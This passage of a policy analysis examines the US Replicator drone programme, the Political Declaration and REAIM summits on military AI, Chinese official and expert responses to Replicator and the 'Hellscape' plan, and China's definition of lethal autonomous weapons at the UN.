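In November 2023, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the Declaration's endorsers included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China. Russia had not endorsed it either. According to Depp, Israel and Pakistan, like India, had not signed by March 2024. Most of America's main military allies therefore supported the Declaration, but China, which Replicator was supposed to deter, did not. Horowitz said that the United States hoped everyone would join.

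China was at first more willing to sign the REAIM summits' own documents. In The Hague in 2023, 57 governments agreed on a general "call to action". They included China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" and China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the "Pathways to Action" (RSIS, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026).

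Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed at the time, though the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. The declaration's content does not easily explain the American refusal. Its principles covered human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The United States had asked other countries to endorse very similar principles in 2023. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign, which suggests that the obstacle was more political than technical.

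### The Declaration since January 2025

The Trump administration seems to have let the Declaration lapse without formally withdrawing from it. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reported in July that the United States "has suspended its efforts" despite considerable support from like-minded states. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn's article on the Spanish summit, described the Declaration's training and advice for other countries as work "previously done" and suggested that REAIM take over some of it. Both had promoted the Declaration, Horowitz as a Pentagon official, so they had little reason to exaggerate its decline.

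The administration also stepped back from similar efforts. In late 2025, the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that set up informal talks on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that the United States did not attend those talks in Geneva in June 2026. China attended and supported a new UN process. Just Security notes that Washington has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a UN role. Kenya plans to host the next REAIM summit in April 2027.

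In November 2026, American diplomats in Geneva were still arguing for voluntary guidelines on autonomous weapons, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* (2026), although Washington had stopped promoting the ones it had written. The administration was more willing to deal with China directly. On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026).

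## How China responded to Replicator

No Chinese ministry appears to have commented publicly on Replicator by name, though Chinese officials have said a lot about American drones in the Taiwan Strait. Their best-known remarks are about Hellscape, the US Indo-Pacific Command's idea of filling the strait with drones to stop an invasion of Taiwan. The command first used that word in August 2023, the month of Hicks's announcement, according to *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study of Chinese military views for the US Naval War College.

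Replicator was a programme for buying drones, and Hellscape is a plan for using them in one particular battle, but the two are linked. In early 2025 an official of the Defense Innovation Unit said that Replicator was meant to field systems in support of Indo-Pacific Command. Choi (2025), in *US Navy confirms drone 'hellscape' for use against PLA in Taiwan Strait*, described the programme's first drones as part of the Hellscape strategy. (Choi writes for the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper that is not a state outlet.) A Chinese official who criticised Hellscape was therefore criticising a plan that Replicator was supposed to supply with drones. But anger about a plan to fight over Taiwan is poor evidence of what Beijing thought about the Pentagon's purchases or about autonomous weapons.

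### What officials said

In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, told The Washington Post that thousands of uncrewed submarines, ships and aircraft would buy time for the United States and its partners to prepare a response to an invasion of Taiwan. Two Chinese spokespeople replied within a day of each other. On 26 June Zhu Fenglian of China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles relations with the island, said the plan exposed the United States' intention to destroy Taiwan for its own interests, according to Zhang Yi's *'Hellscape' remarks send 'dangerous signal'* (2024) in the state newspaper China Daily.

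On 27 June a journalist asked Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, about Hellscape. Wu answered that people who clamoured to turn others' homeland into hell "should get ready for burning in hell themselves". Neither the question nor the answer mentions Replicator in the English text, which a user of China Daily's forum reposted as *Ministry of National Defense's response to US threats and intimidation* (2024).

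How extreme Wu's remarks sound depends partly on the translation. In the reposted text, he calls the American plans "crazy and inhumane". TASS, the Russian state news agency, translated the phrase as "madness in the extreme". Easton's summary makes the remark much more personal, with Wu calling the planners themselves "extremely psychotic".

Global Times' *US hype of 'hellscape' exposes malicious intent of anti-China forces* (2025) reports that Paparo told a congressional hearing in 2025 that the United States should build a hellscape of autonomous systems, and that Zhu repeated her accusation on 16 April. On 28 May her colleague Chen Binhua said that China would never let any force turn Taiwan into a "hell". Zhang Yi's *United States urged to stop stoking Taiwan tensions* (2025) presents this as a reply to American politicians who wanted to strengthen Taiwan's defences, so Chen was borrowing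 the image, not discussing a drone programme.

These officials were complaining about American interference in Taiwan. In their reported remarks, none of them objected to machines choosing whom to kill, which is the main concern of treaty supporters at the UN. Wu came closest with the word "inhumane", but he was describing turning the strait into hell, and he would presumably have said the same if the plan had relied on crewed bombers.

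Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that published Easton's study, goes further than this evidence, writing that senior officials derided both Hellscape and Replicator as unrealistic. He makes the claim in an introduction posted on a China scholar's website as Erickson's *Crossing a Hellscape* (2026), but the official remarks quoted there are all about Hellscape.

### What state and military media said

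State media did discuss Replicator by name. On 31 August 2023, three days after Hicks's speech, the Chinese-language edition of Global Times, a nationalist newspaper belonging to the Communist Party's People's Daily, ran a long feature by Zhang Yifan (2023) on the "复制者" (Replicator) plan. Its tone was very different from Wu's. Zhang Yifan explained that large warships and aircraft had become hard to hide, hard to defend and too expensive to lose, and that Hicks therefore wanted machines that were small, intelligent, cheap and numerous.

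The article gave three reasons for the American decision. The war in Ukraine had shown what drones could do to tanks and ships, even though both armies were improvising. Better communications and AI would let machines divide tasks among themselves with less human intervention. And American politicians feared a long war with heavy casualties, which in Zhang Yifan's view had done more to defeat the United States in Vietnam than any military failure.

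Zhang Yifan did not think Replicator was innovative, because the American military had been moving towards swarms of intelligent drones for years and Hicks was using administrative pressure to make industry deliver them sooner. Zhang gave the Switchblade family of drones as an example of what the services already wanted, about eight months before the Pentagon named the Switchblade 600 as part of Replicator. Zhang also cited a 2022 study by RAND, an American research organisation, that proposed sending drones in first in a war over Taiwan, partly to make Chinese forces use up their ammunition. Zhang left open whether the programme would stay on schedule or work in battle, and predicted that other countries would use the same methods against the United States.

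The feature treats Replicator as a military problem and raises no legal or ethical objection to it, although the newspaper often denounces Washington and the UN took up autonomous weapons a few weeks later. This is one article, but it comments directly on Replicator, which the better-known quotations do not.

The Chinese military's own press was harsher about Hellscape. Easton reports that its flagship outlet called the United States a "paper tiger", unable and unwilling to defend Taiwan, and suggested that Hellscape would fail partly because all of the island's defenders would be dead before American help arrived. This is propaganda, but timing is a real difficulty for short-range drones. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, roughly three times the range of a Switchblade 600, so crews would have to be on the island or on vessels near the invasion fleet before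 they could use the drone.

### What Chinese analysts made of it

Easton found that many of China's military experts took Replicator and Hellscape seriously. They respected the basic idea of using large numbers of cheap drones and saw it as one of the keys to future warfare. Sharman describes some of the less dismissive writers as professionals in the defence industry. Their opinion is better evidence than a press briefing because they were working out what China should do about the drones, but people who build countermeasures also have a professional interest in taking a threat seriously.

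Some observers in Easton's study thought Hellscape was a ploy as well as a battle plan. They believed the United States wanted to weaken China's determination to attack Taiwan and keep Beijing reacting by making it spend heavily on defences. They were right about at least part of this. According to Lau's *Is US replicating what China's been doing for a decade*, Hicks had said she wanted China to keep believing that it would lose too much by attacking.

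The experts proposed several responses:

- developing laser weapons for ships
- improving intelligence and electronic warfare
- attacking American supply lines

Lasers would be attractive against cheap drones because each shot costs little. In February 2025, Chinese military expert Fu Qianshao said that shipborne lasers strike at the speed of light and should be more cost-effective than guns and missiles (Global Times, 2025). Fu was discussing a trend in several navies, including the US Navy, not Replicator in particular. China had shown lasers mounted on land vehicles but had not officially announced one for ships.

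Attacks on supply lines would exploit the short range of weapons like the Switchblade, which have to be transported most of the way to the battle. Sinking one ship on its way to Taiwan could destroy hundreds of drones.

Of the countermeasures that Chinese experts recommended, electronic warfare matters most for the debate about autonomy. The Pentagon's obvious answer to jamming would be a drone that could complete its mission without its operator. Better Chinese jamming would therefore give the United States a stronger reason to build the weapons that most governments at the UN want to restrict, although American planners were already worried about jamming before anyone in China commented on Replicator.

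### Were the harsh words a sign of alarm?

Sharman thinks the American plans "struck a raw nerve in Beijing". Easton is more cautious, concluding that the party authorities find the ideas disquieting but are probably not convinced that the United States has made them work. The Global Times feature and Replicator's own delivery record are consistent with that doubt. The claim that the authorities are disquieted rests partly on the defence ministry's vehement language, but the ministry often uses such language.

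Xinhua's *Chinese military spokesman* (2021) reports that Wu warned supporters of Taiwanese independence in January 2021 that "those who play with fire will only burn themselves". Less than two weeks before the Hellscape briefing, another ministry spokesman, Zhang Xiaogang, said that aggressive separatists would only destroy themselves sooner, according to Xinhua's *"Taiwan independence" separatists destined for destruction, warns defense ministry* (2024). Xinhua's *China warns of 'unbearable price' for interfering in its internal affairs* (2025) reports that Zhang threatened an "unbearable price" in April 2025, after Japanese media described a past exercise with the United States. None of these warnings was about drone swarms. Because Wu had used the image of burning before, and the Americans had named their plan Hellscape, his retort is weak evidence that the plan frightened him.

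The ministry has used stronger language before. At the 2021 briefing, Wu also said that Taiwanese secession "means war", and experts told Xinhua that such an explicit statement was exceedingly rare. In his answer about Hellscape, he said that the Chinese military could fight and win, but he did not set a new condition for going to war.

Chinese spokespeople also had good reason to sneer at Replicator whether or not China's leaders were worried. The program was meant to work partly by convincing those leaders that an invasion would not be worth the losses, so admitting alarm would have helped the Pentagon. The concern that Easton found among Chinese experts is more informative than Wu's statements.

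### Did Replicator spur China's drone programmes?

China was building drones in large numbers long before Replicator began in August 2023. In 2015 Breaking Defense reported a Pentagon estimate that China planned to produce upwards of 41,800 land- and sea-based unmanned systems between 2014 and 2023, at a cost of about $10.5 billion. The figure was a forecast and covered many kinds of machine. Paul Scharre, an American expert on military robotics, thought it pointed mainly to better Chinese surveillance of the surrounding region, but the planned production was far larger than Replicator's.

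Jon Grevatt of the defence intelligence company Janes told Lau in 2023 that Replicator was "actually kind of replicating" what China had been doing for ten years. This is a foreign observer's view, not Beijing's reply, but it is a good reason to expect Chinese experts to find the idea familiar.

China's interest in swarms also predates Replicator. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, Kania (2020) found significant Chinese investment in swarming and robotics but cautioned that it was difficult to judge how sophisticated the resulting weapons were. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank, reports that, by 2020 at the latest, the Chinese military was discussing how one command post could coordinate dozens of drones. By 2021 the military had identified swarms as an area in which it could overtake the United States, according to ISW's *Lessons learned with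 Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

American ideas influenced this work long before Replicator. Chen and Hsu, two Taiwanese officers writing in 2021, traced Chinese research on swarms to a concept that the American military introduced in the late 1990s. This history supports the claim that American programmes encourage Chinese ones, but Replicator came too late to have started the research.

The war in Ukraine is the main rival explanation for what China has done since 2023. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) describes how Chinese analysts identify new methods from that war and how the military turns them into training, purchases and changes to its forces. Chinese naval experts drew lessons from Ukraine's sea drones, and some called for China to develop its own range of unmanned platforms, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Insights From Ukraine's Asymmetric USV Operations*.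 They also noted that Ukraine's successful attacks had been surprise attacks at night, which might be hard to repeat. No public evidence similarly links Replicator to a Chinese purchase.

The strongest evidence that Replicator affected China concerns defences against drones. Chinese experts recommended lasers and electronic warfare in response to Replicator and Hellscape, and in November 2024 a Chinese state company unveiled a new series of lasers to shoot down small drones. Vartarian's *China Unveils New Counter Drone Laser Weapon* mentions Replicator as part of the background, after the heavy use of such drones in Ukraine. But China had already exhibited an anti-drone laser, the LW-30, in 2022. Replicator may have strengthened the argument for buying more such lasers.

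Takahashi Hideyuki, writing for Japan's naval staff college in *Taiwan Strait Crisis and US–China Military Competition* (2025), warned that Replicator could speed up the arms race because it pursued both better weapons and more of them. The prediction is reasonable, and the Pentagon's much larger plans for 2027 make it more plausible. But it is not evidence that China would have built fewer drones if Hicks had never given her speech.

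### China's definition of autonomous weapons

China's position at the UN also predates Replicator. In April 2018 its delegation in Geneva said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not their development. A Chinese working paper for the GGE that month listed five basic characteristics of such weapons. The table applies these characteristics to the Switchblade 600 as advertised and to the hypothetical version that attacks tanks unprompted.

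| Characteristic in China's 2018 paper | Switchblade 600 as advertised | Version that attacks tanks unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal: it carries enough payload to kill | Yes | Yes |
| Fully autonomous: no human intervenes or has control at any stage of the task | No | Arguable, since a person still launches it and sets the area |
| Impossible to stop once started | No, while the radio link works | No, while the radio link works |
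| Indiscriminate: it kills regardless of conditions and targets | No | No, if it can reliably recognise tanks |
| Evolving: it learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | No sign of this | Only if its software keeps learning in use |

The updated drone would be an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 but not under China's definition. The same would be true of the CH-901, a Chinese loitering munition that soldiers also launch from a tube, if its makers gave it the same ability. In 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, complained that Chinese companies were advertising drones capable of fully autonomous lethal strikes. Even those drones would probably fall outside China's definition if their users could recall them or limit their targets.

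Critics conclude that China defined the weapons narrowly so that it could support a ban without giving up anything it wanted to build. The charge is hard to dismiss, because China had little reason to buy the weapons that such a ban would cover. No commander would want a weapon that attacked regardless of the target and could not be stopped, and international humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

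China argued that governments needed to agree on what they were regulating before they negotiated rules, and that existing weapons already used a good deal of automation. It also warned against prejudging the outcome in a way that could hold back AI development. Other governments share these concerns, but a definition could exempt existing defences such as the Phalanx without also exempting a drone that hunts for tanks.

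In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. The unacceptable ones had the five characteristics from 2018. Acceptable ones could be highly autonomous but had to remain under human control, comply with humanitarian law and allow a human to suspend them at any time. This was an improvement, because it put conditions on weapons that China did not want to ban, but some weapons still fit neither category. A Switchblade whose radio link has been jammed can no longer be suspended, so it is not acceptable, but it does not become indiscriminate or start learning, so it is not unacceptable either.

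China's definition of lethal autonomous weapons may help explain why it did not make Replicator an issue at the UN. There is no public sign that Chinese diplomats cited the programme there, though the record is too large to rule it out. The drones that Hicks described did not meet China's definition, and a broader one would have raised questions about Chinese drones. China had already made a more general criticism that plainly applied to the United States. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, nearly two years before Replicator, it urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology.

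### China's votes and the 2026 conference

China abstained on resolution 78/241 in December 2023. It did not vote against the later resolutions, even after the United States did. China said it supported some kind of ban, but it did not want others to decide what the ban covered, so abstaining suited its position. It had taken that position before Hicks's speech, so the abstention is not evidence that China was reacting to Replicator.

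Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push at the November 2026 Review Conference to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to the Guardian's report as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). China was not among the countries leading the effort. When the plan failed, neither the Guardian nor AP blamed China by name. The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, and AP to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

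This makes China look more accommodating than either, and it may have been. But once Russia had refused, no other government needed to do so, and the talks did not establish whether China would accept binding rules for a drone that can be switched off but recognises tanks and attacks them without human approval.
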